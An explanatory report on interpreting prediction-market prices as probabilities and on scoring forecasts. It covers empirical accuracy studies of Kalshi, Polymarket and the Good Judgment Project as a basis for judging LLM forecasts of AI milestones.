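# Can prediction-market accuracy be used to judge LLM forecasts of AI milestones?

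## What does a contract price mean, and how is a forecast scored?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event. The University of Iowa ran one on the 1988 US presidential election. Two commercial exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, now handle billions of dollars of trades a month on sport, elections, inflation, the weather and, on a far smaller scale, progress in artificial intelligence. Traders and journalists commonly read a contract's price as the probability of the event.

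Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also give probabilities for future events, including AI milestones. These are dated, checkable events in AI capability, such as a model reaching a certain score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) or proving an open theorem. One could judge an LLM's forecast by comparing it with a market price for the same milestone. Whether that is a good comparison depends first on what the price measures and on how to score a probability when the event either happens or does not.

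Suppose a contract on the event "a model scores 90% on benchmark X by 31 December" is trading at 20 cents. On the same day, an LLM forecaster (a language model asked for a probability, with or without search tools) puts the chance at 40%.

A contract price needs a yes-or-no event with a date, and not every forecast about AI has one. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked several models to predict future benchmark scores. GPT-5.4 predicted that the score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many academic subjects, would rise from 56.8% to 74% by October 2027. This forecast doesn't include the probability of any score, so comparing it with a contract price requires further assumptions. The contest behind *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) asks for probabilities, but they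 are the chances that an AI system answers a particular test question correctly, with no deadline.

### The contract and its order book

The example is a binary contract that pays $1 if the milestone is reached by the deadline and nothing otherwise. Someone who buys it at 20 cents gains 80 cents or loses 20. Someone else has to take the opposite side by buying a "No" contract at 80 cents, which pays $1 if the deadline passes without a 90% score. On Polymarket, traders' orders set the price. When an order for Yes and an order for No add up to $1, the exchange converts that dollar into one Yes and one No contract and gives each to its buyer.

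Unmatched orders wait in the order book, a list arranged by price. Kalshi calls the person who posts such an order a maker and the person who accepts it a taker. Suppose the best standing offer to buy Yes on benchmark X is 18 cents (the bid) and the best offer to sell is 22 cents (the ask). The four-cent difference is the bid–ask spread. A taker pays 22 cents to buy the contract immediately or gets 18 cents to sell it immediately. A maker can profit from the spread by bidding 18 cents for Yes and 78 cents for No. If takers accept both bids, the maker has paid 96 cents for a pair that is certain to return a dollar. The risk is that only one bid is accepted, perhaps by a taker who knows more than the maker does.

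"The price" of a contract can mean several different numbers. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), a study of Kalshi's first four years, reproduces an order book from May 2025 on whether monthly US inflation would exceed 0.3%. A buyer of Yes could get $33.60 worth of contracts at 32 cents and another $3,336 worth at 33 cents. The best No price was 72 cents, equivalent to a bid of 28 cents for Yes, with only $16.80 available. The last trade had been at 28 cents, and Kalshi displayed the last trade as a percentage, so the site showed 28%. Polymarket would have shown 30%, because it displays the midpoint between bid and ask unless the spread exceeds ten cents, when it also shows the last trade. The two-point difference hardly matters for most purposes, but the amounts on offer do, because a person with less than twenty dollars could have used up the best bid.

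In theory, prices are good estimates because traders who know different things each trade on what they know. Suppose a trader has noticed that a lab's newest model already scores 86% on benchmark X, and so puts the chance of a 90% score at 35%. By that estimate, each Yes contract at 22 cents has an expected profit of 13 cents before fees. The trader buys every contract offered at 22 cents, then at 23 and 24, and the lowest remaining offer rises toward 35 until the trader's money runs out. Another trader knows that the benchmark has enough faulty answer keys to put 90% nearly out of reach, and sells. Both facts have then affected the price, even though the traders never communicated. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) traces this reasoning to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices combine knowledge no single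 planner could collect. It also cites laboratory auctions by Plott and Sunder from 1988, in which trading did combine scattered information, though under controlled conditions.

A market price can be accurate even if many traders are not sensible. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) explains that election markets have stayed accurate although many participants bet on the candidate they liked, because a smaller number of traders at the margin set the price. Even people who try to push a price away from the truth can improve it by giving better-informed traders a reason to come in. This works only if informed traders exist, have money and find the trade worth making, and fees and bid-ask spreads can make it not worth making. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged takers a fee of 7 cents × P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars. With a bid of 18 cents and an ask of 22 cents, a taker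 paying that fee would have needed to believe that the milestone was more than about 23% likely before buying Yes, or less than about 17% likely before buying No. Anyone with an estimate between those figures could only post an offer and hope that someone accepted it.

### When a price equals a probability

When a contract trades at 20 cents, the traders' average estimate of the probability may not be 20%. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski 2005, published in *Economics Letters* in 2006) shows this by assuming traders who hold different beliefs, have limited budgets, care only about expected winnings and are each too small to affect the price. At 20 cents, such a trader who thinks the milestone is 21% likely puts their whole budget on Yes, just as a trader who is certain of it would.

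At 20 cents a dollar buys five Yes contracts, while at 80 cents it buys one and a quarter No contracts. Yes and No contracts exist in equal numbers, so the market can balance only when one-fifth of the money is on Yes. The price therefore reveals that 20% of the money belongs to people who put the chance above 20%, and the rest to people who put it below. It does not reveal how far above or below. Two very different crowds fit:

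- Four-fifths of the money belongs to people who put the chance just under 20%, and one-fifth to people who are certain that the milestone will arrive. The average belief is close to 36%.
- Four-fifths belongs to people who think the milestone impossible, and one-fifth to people who put it just over 20%. The average belief is close to 4%.

A price p is compatible with any average belief between p² and 2p − p². This interval is narrow when p is near 0 or 1 and widest at 50 cents, where it runs from 25% to 75%.

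Few people stake everything they have on a one-point difference of opinion, so in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied to Manski with a model in which traders stake more the further their beliefs are from the price. They gave traders logarithmic utility, a standard assumption about risk under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner. A trader with wealth w and belief q then buys w(q − p) / (p(1 − p)) contracts at price p, where a negative result means buying No. At 20 cents, someone with $1,000 who puts the chance at 30% buys 625 Yes contracts for $125, and someone equally rich who puts it at 10% buys 625 No contracts for $500. The two orders match, and 20 cents is the average of the two beliefs. In general, the price under this assumption equals the average belief weighted by wealth. Manski's two crowds, which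 produce the same price in his model, would produce prices of about 36 and 4 cents in this one.

Under logarithmic utility, the price exactly equals the traders' average belief. This does not hold under most other assumptions, but Wolfers and Zitzewitz argued that the error is usually small. When they spread beliefs evenly over a range of ten percentage points and varied the traders' appetite for risk, the price typically stayed within a point of the average. They also examined the eve of the 2004 US election, when a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents and about 62% of people in polls thought he was more likely to win. Distributions of belief that fitted both numbers, under several attitudes to risk, implied an average belief between 54% and 59%. Manski's bounds for the same price run from 30% to 80%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also compared market prices with the probabilities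 that about 1,300 players per game gave for American football results in a contest. Prices followed the players' average closely, and were more extreme where they differed from it.

Manski accepted the logarithmic result in a postscript but maintained that a price generally depends jointly on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk. The two sides disagree more about which groups of traders are realistic than about the mathematics. Wolfers and Zitzewitz are more convincing for a football match, where opinions cluster. They list exceptions for prices close to 0 or 1, widely scattered beliefs, restricted trading and traders with unusual attitudes to risk. An AI milestone could meet several of these conditions at once, since some traders may think a 90% score is nearly assured while others think it is out of reach, and few traders on either side may have much money in the market.

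Most readers of a price want an accurate forecast, not the traders' average belief. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on an economics blog, answered Manski's finding that the price is not the mean belief with "But who said it was?" The claim for markets had been that their prices predict well, which can be checked by comparing prices with outcomes, whatever the traders believe. Even a price that equals the average belief can be wrong if the traders are wrong together. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) proves that if the people with money in the market lean one way as a group, adding more of them brings the price ever closer to the same incorrect number.

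Prices also reflect things other than beliefs. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists compensation for risk, trading fees, the bid–ask spread, limits on how much one can trade, and stale quotes. If nobody has traded the benchmark X contract for three weeks, its last price predates any model released since. Studies of past prices have also found a favorite–longshot bias, in which low-priced contracts win less often than their price implies. Reading a price as a probability is a reasonable first approximation for a frequently traded contract priced in the middle of the range, but it becomes less reliable as trading thins or the price approaches 0 or 100 cents.

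### Scoring a probability

Once 31 December has passed, the event has either happened or not, and neither 20% nor 40% was simply right or wrong. The most common measure comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could not improve by stating something other than what they thought. With p for the forecast probability and o for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), the usual modern version is

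Brier score = (p − o)²

averaged over all the questions; lower is better. Glenn Brier's own formula adds the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice the modern figure. The main alternative is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

log score = ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

Here higher is better, and the best possible score is 0. Many statisticians put a minus sign in front, which reverses the direction, so it pays to check which version a table uses. For the two forecasts on benchmark X the scores are:

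| Forecast | Brier, if a model reaches 90% | Brier, if none does | Log, if a model reaches 90% | Log, if none does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.92 | −0.51 |

The 40% forecast scores better if the milestone arrives and the 20% forecast scores better if it does not, so a single question is weak evidence of which forecaster is better. Suppose there are many such questions, each with a true chance of 20%. A forecaster who always says 20% then averages a Brier score of 0.16, and one who always says 40% averages 0.20. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the second forecaster's 20-point error. Both scores are strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines this to mean that a forecaster's expected score is best only when the stated probability equals the one the forecaster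 believes. Shading a forecast toward 50%, or toward 0 for effect, therefore worsens the average score.

That average difference becomes clear only over many questions. In the same example, the 40% forecast scores worse by 0.12 on each question where the event fails to happen and better by 0.28 on each where it does. The mean gap of 0.04 is small beside this variation, so it takes about 64 independent questions for the gap to reach two standard errors. Milestones that all depend on the next release from one laboratory are not independent, so 64 of them would provide less evidence than 64 independent questions.

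Two proper scores can also rank the same forecasters differently when neither forecaster is right, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that no amount of data removes the disagreement. For example, if one in ten milestones arrives over a long run, one forecaster might say 1% every time and another 20%. The Brier score, where lower is better, slightly favors the first, by 0.098 to 0.100. The log score, where higher is better, favors the second by a wide margin, −0.36 to −0.47, because a 1% forecast scores −4.6 each time the event happens. A 0% forecast for an event that happens gets a log score of minus infinity, while the worst possible Brier score is 1. Which score is preferable depends on how much harm a confident mistake does, which might matter a good deal to someone planning around AI capabilities.

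Besides its score, a forecaster can be judged on calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A common measure of calibration takes the gap between the stated probability and the share of events that happened, and averages it across groups of forecasts. The magazine Asterisk (2026) applied this measure to Kalshi and Polymarket prices.

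Good calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. Suppose 20 of 100 AI milestones arrive on time. A forecaster who gives every milestone a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which milestones to expect. A second forecaster gives 10% to 80 of the milestones, of which 8 arrive, and 60% to the other 20, of which 12 arrive. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better Brier score (0.12 versus 0.16) because the forecasts separate likely milestones from unlikely ones. Statisticians call this resolution. Brier made the same point about rain forecasts, observing that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are.

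The constant forecast (the base rate) is therefore a better baseline than a coin toss. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used it that way on ordinary Polymarket questions, mostly not about AI. On up to 1,502 questions that settled from the end of June 2025 onward, a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that ended in "yes" scored 0.216. Four Claude models, since superseded and working without search, scored between 0.183 and 0.192, only slightly better than a forecast that ignores the content of the questions. This baseline benefits from hindsight, because nobody knows the share of "yes" outcomes in advance. Brier's forecasters could estimate theirs from climate records, but no comparable record exists for AI milestones, and even choosing which past milestones to count is a matter of judgment.

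### Markets, polls, panels and averaged models

A market is one of several ways to combine many opinions into a single number. Suppose three people put the chance of a 90% score on benchmark X at 10%, 20% and 60%. If they trade with $4,000, $5,000 and $1,000 respectively, and have the logarithmic attitude to risk that Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed, the price is 20 cents. A poll that takes the simple average of their probabilities gives 30%. The market gives more weight to people who are rich or have won earlier bets, and people can skip questions they don't think are worth their attention. A poll weights everyone equally unless the organizer adjusts for past accuracy, and it can cover questions that would attract no traders. Metaculus, a forecasting website, collects probabilities from a crowd without any trading.

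An expert panel is smaller, and its organizer chooses members for what they know. They may answer separately, or discuss the question first and then revise their answers. If the organizer picks people who build benchmarks, the panel is more likely to include someone who knows about the faulty answer keys. That person can explain the problem to the others, which a trader has no reason to do. The result depends heavily on who is chosen, and people who work in one field may share its habits of thought.

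Once someone sets it up, a program can put the same question to several LLMs, or to one LLM several times, and average the probabilities without involving anyone else. It can do this for thousands of questions a day. Averaging repeated answers from one model reduces their random variation but leaves any error they share. Using different models helps more, but perhaps not by much. On the later Polymarket questions, Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.62 between models' squared errors, so when one model got a question badly wrong, the others often got it wrong too. For example, if none of five models' forecasts accounts for the faulty answer keys in benchmark X, their average won't either.

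## How accurate have prediction-market prices been?

Economists first compared prediction-market prices with outcomes using the Iowa market of 1988, whose prices came closer to the presidential candidates' vote shares than opinion polls did. According to the literature review in Bürgi and colleagues' study of Kalshi, later work on the Iowa Electronic Markets also found accurate forecasts and no favorite–longshot bias. The Iowa markets were research markets with a $500 limit on stakes and no fees.

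InTrade, a commercial exchange that has since closed, had a more mixed record. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen reported in 2013 that its prices matched outcomes well shortly before contracts closed. Long before closing, low-priced contracts were overpriced and high-priced ones underpriced. They attributed this to traders discounting distant payouts. Kalshi and Polymarket have since produced far more data, though most of it concerns contracts that settle within days.

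### The bias on Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues collected 46,282 Kalshi contracts on 12,403 events, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. They left out contracts that drew less than $1,000 in trades, stayed open for less than a day or ended with a spread above 20 cents. For the rest, they took the last price before closing and, where trades existed, the price every 24 hours going back ten days, for a total of 156,986 Yes prices. Their abstract's figure of "over 300,000" also counts the matching No prices, which add no information.

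In general, the higher the price, the more often the contract paid. To test for a bias, the three economists fitted a straight line to the profit on a Yes contract, in cents and before fees:

profit = −1.736 + 0.034 × price

If prices were unbiased, both numbers would be zero. The fitted line implies that a 5-cent contract wins about 3.4% of the time, a 50-cent contract about 50%, and a 95-cent contract about 96.5%. This pattern, called the favorite–longshot bias, is small in probability terms, about one or two percentage points at either end.

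A loss of 1.6 cents on a 5-cent contract is almost a third of the stake. People who bought at 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money on average after fees, while those who bought above 50 cents made a small profit. Makers lost 9.64% on the average contract, and takers lost 31.46%. Both averages can be negative even though traders' total gains and losses cancel out before fees, because a 2-cent contract counts as much as a 98-cent one. Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce the pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. In the model, takers are the traders with more extreme beliefs, who would rather pay more than risk not getting a trade.

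The bias may be fading. The price coefficient fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in the first months of 2025, when Kalshi's volume grew sharply as it began taking sports bets.

On Polymarket, the size of the bias depends on what counts as one observation. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analyzed 588 million trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. Polymarket groups related contracts into events, such as an election with one contract per candidate, so a researcher can give equal weight to each contract, each dollar or each event:

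| Equal weight for each | Return below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more | Probability error below 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | −6.3% | +0.28% | +0.24 points |
| Dollar | −19.3% | +0.83% | −0.23 points |
| Event | +4.1% | +0.39% | +0.20 points |

The last column shows how much more (+) or less (−) often the contracts won than their prices implied. The sign flips when each event counts once because longshots did worse in events with many contracts, and even worse in the events that attracted the most longshot money. The dollar-weighted loss is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −47% to +8%.

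The last column matters most to a reader who only wants a probability. Polymarket's cheapest contracts were off by about a quarter of a point on average, however they are counted. Losses were larger for contracts priced around 20 to 25 cents, where the benchmark X contract trades in the running example.

### What a low average score can hide

Kalshi's prices became more accurate as closing approached and the answers became known. Bürgi and colleagues found that the mean absolute error, the average gap between price and outcome, fell each day and dropped steeply on the last. But low-priced contracts remained overpriced. The price coefficient, which measures this bias, stayed between 0.017 and 0.041 at every horizon from ten days before closing to the final trade, with no trend.

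In sports markets, prices seem to be least reliable just before contracts expire. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) examined 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of games and found that prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but departed sharply from calibration as expiry approached. Page had found a similar pattern on InTrade, where traders overpriced losing teams in the last 15 minutes.

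An average score depends heavily on when one records the price. Suppose someone scores 100 contracts the day before they settle. Ninety have obvious outcomes, trade at 1 or 99 cents, and settle as expected. The other 10 are still uncertain and trade at 50 cents. The average Brier score is 0.025, a tenth of what a coin toss would get, even though the prices gave no information about the 10 uncertain questions.

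Events with many contracts also produce low Brier scores. If one of 20 companies will win a contest and each company's contract costs 5 cents, the Brier score is 0.0475 even if traders know nothing about the companies. About two-thirds of the prices in the Kalshi sample were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents.

A skill score partly corrects for this. It is the fraction by which the Brier score falls below a simple baseline's. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis on 188,509 settled Polymarket contracts and 1.9 million daily prices, gives an overall skill score of 0.398, with a range from 0.264 for sport to 0.565 for politics. These scores are respectable, but they make the prices look much less accurate than a Brier score of 0.025 would.

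Sorting contracts by their error can also make prices look more accurate than they were. In *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) studied the 679 of Polymarket's 1,000 largest contracts that had settled and had a price from a week earlier. They called 515 of them well calibrated and reported an average error of about 3 points for these. But this group included only contracts whose prices had missed by 25 points or less, which guaranteed a small average. The other 164 missed by about 55 points on average. Across all 679 contracts, the average error was 15.5 points a week before settlement and 9 points the day before.

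Absolute error is a poor score for probabilities. It is not proper, as defined in the previous section, because a forecaster who thinks an event is 67% likely gets the best expected result by saying 100%. Donald Trump's contract traded at 66.7 cents a week before he won the 2024 election, and Mancino and colleagues' method counts that price as a miss, even though 66.7% might have been exactly the right probability.

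The same difficulty affects the most-quoted criticism of these markets. Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* (2025) studied more than 2,500 political contracts on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the 2024 US campaign. It reported that 93% of markets on PredictIt, an exchange for political bets, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. In DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, Kalshi's Jack Such objected that markets should be judged on calibration, and he called Kalshi "almost perfectly accurate" by that measure.

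Such has a point, since a perfectly calibrated market whose favorites all trade at 60 cents gets 40% of its questions "wrong". But a forecaster who gave every question the base rate would also be well calibrated. The accuracy gap between Kalshi and Polymarket seems to come from the questions each exchange listed. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), a political scientist's account of the study, reports that their accuracy did not differ significantly once Clinton and Huang accounted for the type of question, although PredictIt remained more accurate than both. Niche contracts, such as those on the exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a certain word, were the least accurate.

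Clinton told DL News that accuracy was not really the paper's main point. He cared more that the same contract had different prices on different exchanges and that the daily changes in those prices were largely unrelated. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of a Harris and a Trump contract did not add up to a dollar. Anyone using "the market price" as a benchmark would have to choose an exchange, and the choice could change the result.

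### Subject and time to settlement

How closely prices match frequencies depends on the subject and on the time left, according to Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*. The study began with 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, and a revised version added more Polymarket contracts. Le works with log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and fits

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

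separately for each subject and each period before settlement. If the slope b is 1 and a is 0, prices match frequencies. A slope above 1 means that prices sit too close to 50 cents, which is the favorite–longshot bias in another form, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. The slopes for Kalshi include these:

| Subject | 12–24 hours before | 2 days–1 week | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
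|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Most slopes are near 1 in the last day before settlement and higher at earlier times. The Princeton thesis also found that the bias on Polymarket grows at longer horizons, with an overall slope of 1.112. If a is 0, a political contract priced at 70 cents a few days before settlement corresponds to a probability of about 83%.

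The correction for a contract far from settlement varies a lot by subject. For a contract priced at 20 cents more than a month before settlement, the slope for sports gives a probability of about 8%, while the slope for entertainment gives 21%. Correcting the price of the benchmark X contract would require a slope for AI milestones, which Le does not estimate.

Political prices were by far the worst calibrated, with an average gap of 11.7 points between price and frequency, against 0.7 to 2.2 points for the other subjects. Yet politics had the best Brier score of the six subjects, 0.119 against 0.185 for sports. Political prices separated likely events from unlikely ones very well but stayed too close to 50%. Sports prices were well calibrated but left much more uncertainty about outcomes. These results fit the Princeton thesis, which ranks politics first and sports last on skill. Because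 the ranking depends on the measure, the word "accurate" is hard to apply here on its own.

Bürgi and colleagues, by contrast, found a weaker bias in politics than in most subjects. The samples overlap, but Bürgi and colleagues count each contract at most 11 times, on the closing day and the ten days before it, while Le counts every trade, so heavily traded contracts have far more influence on Le's results. Many political trades also depend on the same event. Le's slopes for contracts on the US Electoral College run from 1.53 to 2.87, but all of those contracts depended on a single presidential election. Allowing for trades that share an event makes Le's standard errors about fifty times larger. Politics still stands out after that adjustment. It also stands out on Polymarket, where its average slope is 1.45, compared with 1.06 for both sports and crypto.

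### Does more trading make prices better?

There is only weak evidence that the bias disappears where a lot of money is at stake, even though a mispriced contract is then worth a professional's time. Bürgi and colleagues split their closing prices into five groups by total volume. The price coefficient was 0.045 in the group with the least trading and between 0.032 and 0.039 in the other four, with no steady decline as volume rose. Average volume ranged from about $1,200 in the lowest tenth of contracts to $526,000 in the highest.

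Larger bets did not come with more accurate prices either. The fifth of contracts with the largest average trade had one of the strongest biases in that study. In Le's Kalshi data, the slope was 1.74 for political trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for those of a single contract. The gap was close to zero in sports, and on Polymarket it did not hold up under Le's check for trades in the same market.

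Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe sorted Polymarket purchases into four groups by how much money had already been traded on the contract. Longshot buyers lost 28.7% in the group with the most earlier trading and between 4% and 7% in the other three. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) reports a regression on 1,019 settled contracts in which the number of trades did not predict the Brier score and contracts with wider spreads scored better. Qin and Yang suggest that wide spreads keep casual bettors away and leave the pricing to specialists, but they do not test this, and one of their key measures exists for only three of eight subjects. Clinton and Huang also found no gain in accuracy from more trading once they compared contracts of the same type.

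The economist Paul Tetlock had reached a similar conclusion in 2008 with data from TradeSports, an earlier exchange for sporting and financial events. Greater liquidity, meaning that people could trade more easily near the last price, did not bring prices closer to the outcomes and sometimes moved them further away. One explanation he offered is that people who leave standing offers don't allow enough for what those who accept them may know.

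Mancino and colleagues' data give some support to the opposite view. They scored the attention each contract received by combining its volume, number of trades and number of traders. A week before settlement, prices were off by more than 25 points for 11% of contracts in the quarter with the most attention, compared with 29% of the rest. But they did not compare contracts of equal difficulty, and some popular contracts may already have been close to certain.

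Traders' skill may matter more to accuracy than trading volume. The Jerusalem Post reported research in which prices moved closer to the eventual result when skilled traders made up a larger share of the activity. Forty-four percent of the accounts classed as skilled in one sample were still classed as skilled in another. Real money may not be necessary. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports that Hypermind, a play-money market, matched the two large exchanges on Brier score and calibration over 1,141 settled markets. Hypermind made this comparison itself, and the questions differed between the platforms.

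These studies found that busy markets are not reliably more accurate than moderately busy ones, but they provide little evidence about contracts that almost nobody trades. Bürgi and colleagues dropped contracts with less than $1,000 of volume, Le dropped those with fewer than ten trades, and Mancino and colleagues looked only at the largest thousand.

### Technology and AI contracts

No large study appears to report the accuracy of AI contracts as a group. Bürgi and colleagues divide Kalshi's contracts into financials, weather, crypto, politics, entertainment, economics and "other". Le puts Polymarket's technology launches in a residual group with celebrity events and memes. Qin and Yang have a science and technology category of 3,969 contracts, but they report its trading costs and not its calibration. It would be possible to separate out AI contracts, since *Semantic Non-Fungibility and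 Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) used a language model to sort contracts into 20 subjects, including "AI & Computing".

The closest evidence on AI contracts comes from the "Tech" category in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's Polymarket data, which had 3,656 settled contracts and about 1% of the money. With each contract weighted equally, purchases below 10 cents lost 20.7% (95% interval: −36% to −6%) and purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.8%. With each dollar weighted equally, the loss on purchases below 10 cents was 18.9%, with an interval that includes zero. Technology contracts therefore seem to have the usual favorite-longshot bias, roughly as strong as in crypto and politics when each contract is weighted equally. The category's 4,308 traded contracts, settled or not, belong to only 1,016 events, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe do not report how many of the contracts concern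 AI.

Applying a correction from other subjects to AI contracts would be risky. Le built a model that predicts the slope from the subject, the time to settlement and the size of the trade. The model did well at predicting single cells of the table that Le had left out, but poorly when Le left out a whole subject, which is the situation AI contracts are in.

### Where prices have been accurate

Prices have matched frequencies best for sports and crypto contracts within about a week of settlement. Le suggests that sports prices do well because the relevant information is public, numerical and continuous. For example, scores update live and teams publish injuries on a schedule. That would also explain why sports prices lose their advantage more than a month ahead, when there is little to observe. Weather prices are too extreme in the last hours before settlement, with slopes as low as 0.69,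 even though weather information is also public and updated quickly. Le thinks traders overreact to the latest forecast.

Prices did badly when the outcome depended on a decision that few people knew about. A week before the deadline, Polymarket put the chance of US strikes on Iran by the end of February 2026 at 17%, and the chance that Ali Khamenei would no longer be Iran's leader by then at 1.9%. Both events happened. Mancino and colleagues argue, probably correctly, that any forecaster would have struggled with such contracts. Good average accuracy on football matches and inflation figures is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on contracts like these.

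The evidence is also much better for contracts near settlement than for distant ones. Bürgi and colleagues look no further than ten days before settlement, and Mancino and colleagues no further than seven. Le's longest period is "over one month", which groups a contract five weeks from settlement with one two years away.

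## Do markets forecast better than experts and forecasting teams?

A fair comparison between markets and other forecasters requires both to answer the same questions at the same time, and few studies meet this condition. The best evidence comes from a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Its questions were mostly about world politics, such as whether a leader would stay in power. The winning team, the University of Pennsylvania's Good Judgment Project, used its thousands of volunteers to test forecasting methods against each other.

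### Markets against prediction polls

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues on the project reported the first large randomized test of prediction markets against prediction polls, which ask people for probabilities. More than 2,400 people, each randomly assigned to a market or a poll, forecast 261 events over two seasons. Some poll participants worked alone and others in teams of up to 15, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The researchers moved the top performers elsewhere after each season, so the comparison covers good amateurs but not the project's best forecasters.

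The market had an order book, as Kalshi and Polymarket do, but traders used play money and competed on a leaderboard. The poll participants could change their probabilities at any time, and the researchers ranked them by Brier score.

In both seasons, the market price was more accurate than the simple average of the poll answers. But the team polls beat the market when the researchers combined the answers with a statistical formula that discounted old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and recalibrated the average. The team polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

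### How the pooling formula works

A simple average gives a January forecast that was never updated the same weight in May as a new one. The formula therefore gives old forecasts less weight or drops them. In the project's fourth season, the version for ordinary teams used only the most recent 20% of forecasts on each question (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Crowd prediction systems*).

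The formula then weights people's forecasts by their past accuracy. In the same season, the most accurate forecaster on the ordinary teams counted about 16 times as much as the median one. A market does something similar, because traders who have won more have more money to bet.

The last step, extremizing, pushes the average away from 50%. If several people each have a different reason to think an event likely, the reasons together justify more confidence than any one of them has. With p for the average, the formula is

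extremized probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

The project used data from earlier seasons to set a at 1.5 for ordinary teams, which multiplies the log-odds by 1.5. Extremizing a poll is therefore the same kind of correction that Le's slopes imply for prices too close to 50 cents.

Suppose five people forecast whether two countries will sign a trade agreement by the end of June. In March, one says 30% and another says 40%, and neither updates their forecast. In May, after the negotiators publish a draft, the other three say 60%, 70% and 80%. The simple average of all five is 56%. Dropping the two March forecasts raises it to 70%. The person who said 80% has the best record and gets four times the weight of each of the other two, so the average becomes (60 + 70 + 4 × 80) / 6 = 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Raising 3 to the power of 1.5 gives odds of about 5.2 to 1, or 84%.

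If the countries sign, the formula improves the Brier score from 0.19 for the simple average to 0.03. If the talks collapse, it worsens the score from 0.31 to 0.70. The formula improves accuracy overall only if the recent, skilled and agreeing forecasters are usually right.

The project could measure what each step contributed because, in its third season, traders in one market had to state a probability with every order. The same 535 people therefore produced both a price and a poll on 113 questions. These are the results on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale:

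| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% only | 0.249 |
| Also weighted by record | 0.217 |
| Also extremized | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

Dropping old forecasts and weighting forecasters by their track record each improved the poll's score by about 0.03, and extremizing improved it by less than 0.01. The final difference between the poll and the market price could easily be due to chance. But the average of the two was significantly more accurate than the price alone, so the traders evidently had information that the price did not reflect. The poll did best relative to the price when the bid–ask spread was wide or the question was still months from being resolved.

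### Choosing better forecasters

Each season, the project gave the top 2% of participants in each group the title of superforecaster. By the fourth season it had enough of them to fill both a market and a set of polling teams. Atanasov and Witkowski's team compared these with an ordinary market and ordinary teams, each more than three times as large, on the same 136 questions. The scores are again on the 0-to-2 scale:

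| Forecasters | Simple average of polls | Market price | Polls with the full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (404 in the market, 430 in polls) | 0.228 | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters (122 in the market, 139 in polls) | 0.166 | 0.173 | 0.156 |

Replacing ordinary forecasters with superforecasters improved the score by 0.04 to 0.06, whichever method combined their forecasts. Switching from a market to a poll with the full formula improved it by less than 0.02, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A simple average of the superforecasters' forecasts beat the full formula applied to everyone else's. Superforecasters were better at separating events that would happen from events that would not, but the ordinary groups were about as well calibrated.

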